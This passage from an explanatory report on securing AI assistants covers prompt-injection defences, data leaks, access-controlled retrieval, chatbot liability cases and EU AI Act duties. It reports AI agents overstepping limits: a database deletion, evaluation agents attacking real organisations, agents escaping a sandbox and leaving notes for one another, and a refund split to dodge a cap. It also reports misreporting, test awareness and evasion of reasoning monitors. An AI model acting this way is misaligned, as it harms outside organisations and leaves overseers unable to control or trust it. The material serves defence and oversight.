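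Most of the protection came from the explicit limits, which reduced the rate of successful attacks on AgentDyn from 53.7% to 9.1%. The past records brought it down further, to 1.4%. RATION takes the explicit limits from the user and assumes the user is honest. A dishonest customer who asks for a £400 refund would set her own limit at £400, so the shop would still need its fixed cap.

Du and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how RATION worked and kept revising their injections. In DTap's telecoms tasks, the attack success rate rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. Most successful attacks tampered with the descriptions of each tool given to the model. Restoring the original descriptions before each run cut the rate to 1.2%. RATION used about a third more tokens than an undefended agent on these tasks, while Progent used 2.6 times as many.

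### Who writes the policies

These designs all need someone to decide what the agent may do. An ordinary phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent's purpose changes with every request. If a programmer asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in a project tracker, it needs only to open that page and write in the comment box. If she then asks for a summary of the issue, it no longer needs to write. By then it has also read text from outsiders, which might influence any new policy the model proposes.

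The kettle shop's assistant has only a handful of tools and the shop already has a returns policy, so a programmer could write the rules in a few days and would then mainly have to keep them up to date. A company whose agents use hundreds of tools has much more work to do. A missing rule may let an attack through, and an overly strict one will block legitimate work until someone reports the problem.

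Having a model write the policy saves labour, but the model can get it wrong. *CapLite* (2026), a design for small models, does not use security rules written by a model. It still depends on a plan, and 42.8% of the failures in its analysis came from plans in which the intended changes were wrong or missing.

Nikolaou and colleagues check the plan before the agent acts. Their software converts CaMeL's program into a map of every path it could take and tests each path against rules about order and completion. The shop could require every refund to follow an order lookup, and every complaint to end in either a decision or a referral to staff. CaMeL's own policies can't easily express the second rule, because they examine one tool call at a time. If a path breaks a rule, the software sends a description of the problem to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. The method simplifies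 loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

### Asking a person

When a rule can't determine whether to allow an action, the shop can have a person approve it. This works only if that person pays attention. Suppose the assistant handles 200 refunds a day, one refund in 2,000 results from an attack, and a clerk takes 30 seconds to check each. The clerk will spend 100 minutes a day on approvals and see an attack about once every ten days. After hundreds of legitimate refunds in a row, people tend to approve the next one without reading it, a problem known as approval fatigue.

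Attackers can also target an agent's user directly. Christodorescu and colleagues studied 11 attacks on agents and listed human weakness as a factor in some, including one on ChatGPT Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. Some users turn approvals off, as the developers exposed to the Cursor attack had done.

The shop can make approval more reliable by asking for it less often. If only refunds over £50 need approval, and one in ten exceeds that amount, the clerk has 20 to check each day and can spend five minutes on each without spending more time overall. Labels like CaMeL's can reduce the number further. When the amount and the recipient both come from the order record, an injected email cannot have changed them, so the clerk can concentrate on refunds that depend on something a customer wrote.

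The clerk also needs independent information. If the approval screen shows only the assistant's summary, "manager has agreed to a full refund", the clerk is relying on the same email that misled the model. The screen should show the order, the payment history and the source of each claim.

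## Data exposure and wrong answers when nobody is attacking

A company can leak confidential data or mislead its customers without being attacked. An employee might paste a contract into the wrong chatbot, or an AI assistant might quote an outdated returns policy. Safeguards designed to detect malicious users or planted instructions do not help in these cases.

### Employees who paste secrets into chatbots

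The best-known early case was at Samsung in spring 2023. Asia News Network's *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* reports that the company's chip division found three cases in which engineers had put sensitive material into ChatGPT. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) reports that one employee uploaded confidential source code to get help with a faulty database, and another shared an entire meeting to get minutes written.

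Samsung temporarily banned such tools and warned staff that they could be fired for breaking its security rules. In a memo described by Carrier Management (2023), the company explained that data on outside servers is hard to retrieve or delete and might reach other users. It is unclear whether any of Samsung's data did. Samsung also promised to build its own tools for translating and summarising documents, since the engineers would still want to save time on ordinary work.

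Three years later, many employees still use AI through accounts their employers do not control. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which found that 67% of users reached AI services from company devices through non-corporate accounts. Unapproved AI use, known as "shadow AI", was the third most common non-malicious insider action that Verizon detected, and its share had risen fourfold in a year.

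According to *Shadow AI Surges as Top Insider Threat*, a blog post by Kiteworks, which sells data controls, Verizon based its ranking of what people upload on 858,440 events recorded by software that looks for sensitive data leaving a company. Source code came first by a large margin, followed by images and structured data, and 3.2% of policy violations involved research or technical documents. Such software records only what its owner has set it to recognise on the machines it monitors, so it would miss a clerk who photographs her screen with her own phone.

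Surveys can cover some of that behaviour, though they depend on people answering honestly. In a 2025–2026 survey reported by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, 43% said they shared sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge.

### What a provider can promise

Providers can promise business customers not to train on their text, which keeps it out of the model's weights, where a later user might otherwise extract it. Gordon reports that in 2023 OpenAI could train on what people typed into ChatGPT, but was adding an opt-out and said it would exclude business subscribers automatically. The consequences of pasting source code into ChatGPT therefore depended partly on the type of account the engineer used.

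A short retention period reduces how much a later breach of the provider's systems could expose, but it also leaves the provider less data for detecting misuse. Encryption protects data from someone who intercepts it on the network or steals a disk, but it does not normally hide the text from the provider while the model processes it.

All these terms apply only to specific accounts. If a clerk at the kettle shop pastes a customer list into her personal chatbot account, that account's terms apply, even if the shop has negotiated different terms for its own accounts. The shop has to choose an approved service, make it convenient enough that staff will use it, and block other services on its computers.

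It also has to classify its data, which the provider can't do for it. For instance, it might let staff enter product descriptions into any chatbot, order records into only the approved one, and passwords into none.

Many companies have not done this work. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* cites IBM's 2026 study of data breaches, in which 68% of organisations had no governance to manage AI or detect shadow AI, up from 63% a year earlier. In the same study, 53% did not encrypt their sensitive data both in storage and in transit, and a provider's encryption does not protect a copy that the customer keeps unencrypted.

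### A staff assistant that finds the payroll

An approved service can still show employees information they should not see. Suppose the kettle shop gives its office staff an assistant that uses documents on the company's shared drive to answer questions. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input.

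The software first splits every document into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. When someone asks a question, the software converts the question the same way and picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

To save time, the programmer runs the indexing under an administrator's account that can open every file, so the payroll spreadsheet goes into the index along with the holiday rota and the supplier price lists. A clerk preparing a budget asks what the returns team costs each month. The closest match is in the payroll spreadsheet, so the model adds up three colleagues' salaries and lists each one in its answer.

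The clerk could not have opened that spreadsheet on the drive, but the index had copied the text of each file without the list of people allowed to read it.

Refusal training cannot fix this, because the finance manager might ask the same question and should get the answer. Nothing in the question or the spreadsheet's text shows who may read it, and the provider knew nothing about the shop's staff when it trained the model. A model that refused every question about salaries would be no use to the finance manager when she needed salary data, and it would not tell the clerk her own salary.

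The shop could describe the clerk's role in the prompt and instruct the model to withhold payroll data from her. But the salaries would still be in the model's input, so it would have to make the right decision every time. It might refuse to list the salaries but still give the team's total, which the clerk could divide by three to estimate each salary if the three colleagues are on the same grade.

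Checking her rights at retrieval solves the problem before the model is involved:

1. The indexing software stores, with each passage, the groups of employees who may open the original file.
2. The clerk signs in, and the application looks up her groups in the staff directory. It ignores anything she types about her role.
3. The application searches only the passages that at least one of her groups may read.
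4. Before it sends any passage to the model, it checks with the drive that she can still open the file, in case her permissions have changed since the indexing.

The clerk's question now retrieves nothing from the payroll, while the finance manager's retrieves all of it. Both use the same model.

The application should search only the passages the clerk is allowed to read, instead of searching everything and then removing forbidden passages from the results. If it took the five closest passages and then removed the forbidden ones, all five might be payroll entries she may not read. She would get no answer even if a budget summary she is allowed to read came sixth.

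Natanzi and Tang say that protection has to match where the data is. For example, a defence against memorised training data does not fix overly permissive retrieval, and access rules for retrieval do not protect a password in the system prompt.

Ordinary security advice does not always cover this problem. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends that companies restrict an internal model to authorised users and encrypt the data sent between it and their applications. The shop could do both and still expose the payroll, because the clerk is an authorised user. RAND also recommends restricting the model's access to internal services. The shop could apply the same idea by leaving the payroll folder out of the index, which may be the simplest solution if only two people need to ask about it.

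Checks at retrieval only work if the drive's permissions are right. If someone once shared the payroll with the whole company by mistake, the clerk will pass every check. Nobody may have noticed the file before, but now an ordinary question can turn it up, so the shop should review its permissions before building the index. Copies can also expose the data. A manager might paste the salaries into meeting notes in an open folder, or the application might save the finance manager's answer and reuse it when the clerk asks the same thing. Saved answers need the same restrictions as the documents they draw on.

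IBM's 2026 study covered 602 companies, and 92% of those that had an AI-related incident had inadequate access controls for their AI systems (Joos, 2026, *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*). The figure in IBM (2025) was 97%. These incidents include attacks, and the percentages do not show how many companies without an incident lacked the same controls. If nearly all of them did, the 92% would be little evidence that poor access control caused the incidents. A more informative finding is that companies with open-source and proprietary models fared almost equally, which suggests that the choice of model was not the main problem.

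### Mixed-up customers and forgotten logs

A provider is responsible for keeping its customers' data apart, and the shared storage of prompts that researchers detected at seven services was a failure of this kind. But everyone who uses the kettle shop's assistant reaches the model through the shop's single account, so the shop has to keep those people's data apart itself.

Natanzi and Tang list contamination between users' memories among the risks of applications that store information from one conversation for use in another. If the shop's assistant files its notes by surname, for example, one Ms Patel may ask where her order is going and receive another Ms Patel's address. The shop can prevent this by filing notes by account number and retrieving only the signed-in customer's.

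Logs are easier to overlook. Developers often record all of a model's inputs and outputs to trace errors. When the finance manager asks a question about salaries that she is allowed to ask, the answer goes into the log, where the spreadsheet's permissions no longer apply and any developer may be able to read it. The shop's copy may stay on a server for years, even if the provider deletes its own after 30 days.

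The shop still needs some records, and RAND recommends regularly auditing how people use a model. The shop could log which documents the assistant retrieved instead of their contents, let only a few people read full conversations, and delete them after a fixed period.

### Why an assistant with the right documents still makes mistakes

Retrieval can also reduce wrong answers, because it supplies facts that the model did not learn in training. A provider can help every customer by making its model less likely to make things up and more likely to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information. But the kettle shop has to supply its own current facts, such as this month's returns policy.

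| What goes wrong | Example at the kettle shop | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| No document covers the question | The policy does not mention gifts, so the model invents a rule | The provider, by training the model to admit gaps; the shop, by writing the rule |
| A document is out of date | Last year's 60-day policy is still in the index | The shop |
| The search selects the wrong passage | A private customer gets the terms for trade buyers | The shop |
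| The model misreads the passage | "30 days from delivery" becomes 30 days from purchase | Mainly the provider; the shop can test for it |
| The model applies the right rule to the wrong facts | It offers a refund on an item sold as final clearance | The shop, by supplying the order record |

A chatbot can invent a rule that sounds just like a real one. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that in April 2025 the support chatbot for the code editor Cursor made up a policy that limited users to one device. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* warns that a chatbot can also describe a policy accurately but misapply it to a particular customer. That error is harder to spot than an invented rule because the stated policy is correct.

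*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) measured errors in commercial legal research tools that answer from databases of cases and statutes. The test used more than 200 questions, some with false premises. The tools gave false answers, or cited sources that did not support their claims, between 17% and 33% of the time. They did better than GPT-4 without such a database. The tools dated from 2024, so today's may be considerably more accurate. The unsupported citations still matter because a reader who sees a link to a real case may not open it.

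Results from legal research say little about questions on kettles, so the shop has to test its own assistant. It could take a random sample of customers' questions, have staff write the correct answers, and compare them with the assistant's. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* questions is

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

An assistant that gets 3% of answers wrong has about a 5% chance of answering 100 test questions without an error. A perfect score on 100 questions therefore cannot rule out an error rate close to 3%, which would mean about 600 wrong answers a year if the assistant handles 20,000 questions a year. It takes about 300 questions without an error to give the same confidence that the rate is below 1%. The shop should repeat the test when it changes its policy or the provider changes the model.

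### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how a wrong answer can cost the deployer money. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the policy did not apply after travel.

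Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid C$1,630.36 for flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the refund within the 90 days, but Air Canada did not pay it. In February 2023 one of the airline's representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there.

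Rivers decided the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it had negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was on its website, but did not explain why the "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the site against another.

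With bereavement fares, the flights would have cost C$979.48. Rivers awarded the difference of C$650.88, plus interest and tribunal fees, for a total of C$812.02.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the case does not establish that a language model invented the policy, though people often cite it as an example of this. If the wrong rule came from a script or an outdated document, a better model might have repeated it. The tribunal also did not consider whether a supplier of the chatbot should share the cost. The Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) lists that among the questions courts have yet to settle. It adds that the decision does not bind courts in England and Wales, but that they are likely to take a similar approach.

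### Which answers bind the company

A Chinese case from January 2026 had the opposite outcome. A user asked an AI application about a university, and it described a campus that does not exist. Sixth Tone reports that when he presented evidence of the error, the application promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) in compensation if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the developer there for nearly 10,000 yuan and lost.

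Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG explains that the court did not treat the promise as binding, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot act as a company's representative. According to CADE's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors*, the user would have had to show both concrete damage and fault by the developer. Neither side appealed.

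The two decisions come from different legal systems, but both considered whether the company had been at fault. Air Canada could have checked its chatbot's answers against its own fares policy, whereas the Chinese developer, which both built and ran its application, could hardly have checked every fact about every university. A kettle shop whose assistant misstates the shop's own returns policy is much closer to Air Canada's position.

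A company can avoid some of these disputes by deciding in advance what its chatbot may offer. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, reports that BMW Toronto's chatbot offered a customer $27,162.79 for his car and the dealership then withdrew the offer. According to the Miami Herald, the customer had not known he was dealing with a chatbot, and the dealership agreed to honour the offer after media scrutiny. No court ruled on whether it had to. Only staff now make such offers.

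The kettle shop could similarly have its assistant display the relevant clause of the current policy word for word when customers ask about returns, while the payment software calculates refunds and staff decide on exceptions. Mondaq points out that a chatbot can also receive messages that trigger a legal process, so the shop would need to send formal complaints to someone who can deal with them in time.

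A notice that answers may be wrong can help too. Liang says clear, repeated warnings are among the measures that have helped AI companies defend against claims in China. But a customer cannot tell from a general warning which answer is wrong, and Rivers did not expect Moffatt to check the chatbot against another page. Displaying the clause itself is safer, as long as someone updates it when the policy changes.

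## When the model exceeds its authority

An agent can do harm even when nobody has attacked it and its user has made a reasonable request. A clerk at the kettle shop might ask an office agent to tidy the order database, then find that it has deleted every order more than a year old. The agent has exceeded its authority, which covers only what the people who run it have permitted.

### Three ways to overstep

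Sometimes the agent misunderstands an instruction. The clerk wanted the agent to merge duplicate entries, but "tidy" can also mean "throw things away". A more precise request would have prevented the loss, and so would showing her a list of the planned changes first.

An agent may also understand a limit and exceed it to complete its task. Suppose the shop tells its assistant to settle complaints and never to refund more than £50, and a customer returns a broken kettle that cost £60. The assistant issues two refunds of £30. Clearer wording might help, but it would be more reliable to have the payment software apply the limit to the total refunded on each order.

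In other cases, someone believes there is a limit that nobody has set. The shop's owner may assume that the assistant can only read order records, while the programmer has given it an account that can also change them. If the assistant "corrects" a delivery address, it hasn't broken any rule it was given, and the shop has to fix the account's permissions.

Real incidents often have more than one of these causes. Comparing the operator's instructions with what the operator's systems allowed the model to do helps tell them apart.

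### The Replit deletion

As with the refund cap, a limit stated in the prompt only makes an unwanted action less likely, while limits set by credentials or network rules still apply if the model doesn't follow the prompt. For example, a model cannot delete orders using a login that can only read the shop's live database.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. According to his public posts, the agent then wiped the application's live production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It also told him that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back, but he tried this and it worked.

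The freeze was only text in a conversation, and the agent still had access to the production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

Replit built its agent on other companies' models. Those providers can train a model to respect a freeze, but they don't control which databases a customer's agent can log in to. Emptying a table is routine on a test database, so a provider can't simply block the command for everyone.

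### Tests that reached real organisations

In summer 2026, three organisations disclosed that models had acted against outside systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The testers had asked the models to break into something, so the models exceeded their authority by choosing the wrong targets. To measure the models' full abilities, all three had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work.

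| Tester | Internet access it intended | What happened | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with the contractor Irregular | None | A mistake left the connection open | Models broke into three organisations |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open access | Agents used it against outsiders | None found |
| OpenAI | None, apart from an internal service for installing software | Agents got out through that service | Agents broke into Hugging Face and used other outside accounts |

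Anthropic started looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed its own on 21 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in six runs, the earliest from April. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but it had not said where they could look.

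In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Mythos 5 published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

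Telling the models that they had no internet access did more harm than good, because the connection was open and the false statement gave them a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the machines was 2026.

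Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and what people intend. That description fits the open connection better than it fits Opus 4.7's behaviour. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real, but that recognition never led it to stop. The internal model, the newest of the three, did stop once it concluded that its target was real, though it had scanned about 9,000 targets by then. Anthropic cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. It also says that checking every connection beforehand and monitoring the runs live would have helped expose the problem sooner.

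The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately left internet access open so that agents could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

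The runs influenced one another, so those proportions are not reliable rates. One agent's sustained effort accounted for most of the actions, and later agents found and used instructions it had left in public. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the volunteer reviewer, who rejected the code.

AISI used detailed network controls in its other evaluations but not in this one, and it had no system for watching the agents as they worked. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. On 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI now says that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

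### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Unlike the other two testers, OpenAI had an enforced limit. Its agents worked in isolated virtual computers and could install software only through an internal service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet. They then looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did a smaller part.

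Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Later they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart, but they all used the same login for the software service and began leaving notes for one another there. This made it much more dangerous for any one agent to find a way out. If one run in 1,000 finds a way out, 1,000 separate runs will produce about one escape. But if that agent can tell the others how it got out, hundreds may escape.

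OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. The first note appeared on 12 May, and agents had reached the internet by 26 May. Around then, an internal team observed both kinds of activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After the agents' activity crashed the software service on 4 July, OpenAI removed the shared login and blocked the flaws it knew about. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

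The alert that led OpenAI to shut the test down came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

OpenAI had trained the model and already had monitors that search a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not connected them to this test. The leaders who dealt with the July crash also did not know about the agents' message board. Providers can make the same mistakes as deployers when they use their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's list of approved commands.

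In a later update on its Astra models, OpenAI said it believed the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. That is plausible, partly because its classifiers flag this kind of hacking work as unsafe, but they would also have interfered with the test itself. Anyone testing a model without them has to rely on containment.

OpenAI also calculated that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring, which may have inflated the result. An alert also helps only if someone stops the run in response, and no one did after the alert on 27 June.

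### What training can change

Training can teach a model to exceed its authority. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. In one of OpenAI's tasks, an agent had to set a particular time for a post on a practice website, but the site offered no way to do so. The agent gained control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

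Agents seem more likely to exceed their authority when a task is impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the hacking test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. Some agents already had the right answer but kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the test also checked how they found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

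AISI similarly found that in some of its runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. But agents also exceeded their authority in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so impossible tasks are only part of the explanation.

OpenAI is expanding training that rewards a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Deployers can help by making it acceptable for the model to fail. The kettle shop could give its assistant a tool for passing a complaint to staff, and avoid instructions such as "resolve every complaint", which leave no room for using it.

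Clear instructions also help. OpenAI reran the hacking test with the system prompt and harness from its public products. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its tool calls. In preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to attack systems outside the test fell by up to a factor of 100. OpenAI changed the prompt and harness together, so the effect of the prompt alone is unknown. Even after a hundredfold reduction, a model that does enough work can still cause many incidents.

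Newer models sometimes overstep more often than older ones. OpenAI reported at release that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. It later reported that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, committed fewer violations of security and safety restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports an AISI finding that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations. Both results may be right because the tests differ, so a deployer would need to test its own agent on its own tasks.

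### What containment can change

A deployer's expected loss from overstepping has much the same form as its loss from prompt injection:

*N* × *t* × *e* × *c*,

where *N* is the number of tasks, *t* the share in which the model attempts something forbidden, *e* the chance that the attempt gets past the controls, and *c* the average cost when it does. Training mainly lowers *t*. Containment lowers *e*, and it can lower *c* too.

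Suppose the kettle shop's agents carry out 50,000 tasks a year and attempt something forbidden in one of every 1,000, or 50 times a year. A better-trained model might cut that to five, but if its login can delete the order database, one attempt may be enough to ruin the shop. With narrow permissions, most of the 50 attempts would end in an error message. A backup that the agent's login cannot change or delete would limit the damage from the rest.

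A persistent and capable model can raise both *t* and *e*, because it tries more often and is better at finding gaps. The two are therefore less independent than the formula makes them look. OpenAI's agents had only one permitted route out of their sandbox, and they found flaws in that route that its developer had not known about.

OpenAI has since required two layers of network isolation for high-risk code, one around each sandbox and another around the whole cluster. It is also adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. The kettle shop does not need such elaborate controls, but it could allow its agents to contact only a short list of servers. Its software could also suspend an agent after several forbidden calls in a row, which may mean that the agent is looking for a way around a limit.

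### The release that OpenAI withheld

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it also failed to report accurately what it had done.

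According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. But it sometimes carried on without permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was hard to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within limits. The same problem arises when the kettle shop's assistant handles a £60 refund with a £50 cap.

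Only the provider can withhold a model from everyone. This protects even deployers with no controls of their own, but it does not protect outsiders from models the provider runs internally. The model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for release. On 20 September, another internal model got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions during training and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that an alert came after 15 minutes but that the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. In August, OpenAI had said that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models.

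OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes the card's main findings. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that examine its reasoning. Thezvi argues that alignment may therefore have declined despite the similar scores, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

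A deployer that relies on an agent's own account of its work may not find out that the agent has exceeded its authority. Lemkin's agent wrongly told him that he could not recover his data. The kettle shop's software handles every tool call, so it can record which calls the assistant attempted and which ones succeeded. Staff can then check the assistant's reports against that record.

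## How law and standards divide the duties

Most of the measures described so far are voluntary. A model provider decides how much training and screening to pay for, and a retailer decides whether to cap its refunds. Lawmakers and standards bodies have begun to assign some of these tasks to particular companies. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is the broadest of these laws and places duties on both model providers and the companies that deploy their models.

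### Who is who under the AI Act

The Act also uses the word "provider", but more broadly. Its definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, covers anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name, even free of charge. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* describes a deployer as anyone using an AI system "under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional.

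The company that trained the kettle shop's model is therefore a model provider. If the shop builds an assistant on that model and runs it under its own name, the shop is probably both a system provider and the deployer. If it buys a finished assistant, the software company that sells it is the system provider. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act also covers providers based outside the EU that supply the EU market.

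In July 2026, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Its preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

| Rules | Who has the duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (Articles 53 and 55) | Model provider | 2 August 2025 for new models; 2027 for older ones |
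| Telling people about AI (Article 50) | System provider or deployer, depending on the case | 2 August 2026 |
| New ban on certain sexual material (Article 5) | System provider and deployer | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | System provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | System provider and deployer | 2 August 2028 |

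A refund assistant is probably not high-risk, so the last two rows would not affect it. The shop must still make sure customers know they are dealing with AI. Stephenson Harwood's *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI* (2026) stresses that the core transparency duties took effect on schedule and apply to both old and new systems.

If the shop also used AI to rank job applicants, that system would be high-risk. But a high-risk system launched before December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. Providers retire models regularly, so regulators will have to decide whether moving a system to a new model counts as a significant design change.

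### What model providers owe

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* shows that authorities and companies that build on the model get different information. Authorities can request a file on how the provider trained and tested the model, including its evaluation results. The list for companies, in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12*, begins with the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, and the provider's acceptable-use policies. This minimum list does not require figures on how often prompt injections succeed, although a shop that builds on the model would find those figures more useful than most of what it does receive.

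Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose abilities could cause serious harm across the EU's market or society. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, these providers must test the models against attack, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the machines it runs on. These duties clearly cover a jailbreak that unlocks help with biological weapons, but almost certainly not an injection that gets someone a £400 refund, because the tests are meant to find risks on a much larger scale.

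These duties had little force in their first year. Stieffatre reported in *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* that the Commission could not penalise model providers until 2 August 2026.

### What deployers owe

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' main duties, which apply only to high-risk systems. Deployers must follow the system's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with real authority, and keep any system logs they control for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must also ensure it is relevant and representative.

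A deployer that has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed must stop using it and tell both the provider and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. That order makes sense if the fault is in the model, because other customers may have the same problem. But "provider" here means the provider of the system, which may not be the company that trained the model. If the kettle shop built its own applicant-ranking tool, the shop itself would be the provider, and Article 26 would not require it to inform the company that trained the model.

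### A ban that treats safeguards and use differently

The law divides the two sides' duties most clearly in the Omnibus's new ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A system provider breaks the ban if it designs a system for this purpose, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent it. The preamble's examples of possible measures include refusal training, input and output filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. The measures must reflect the state of the art and account for foreseeable attempts to get around them.

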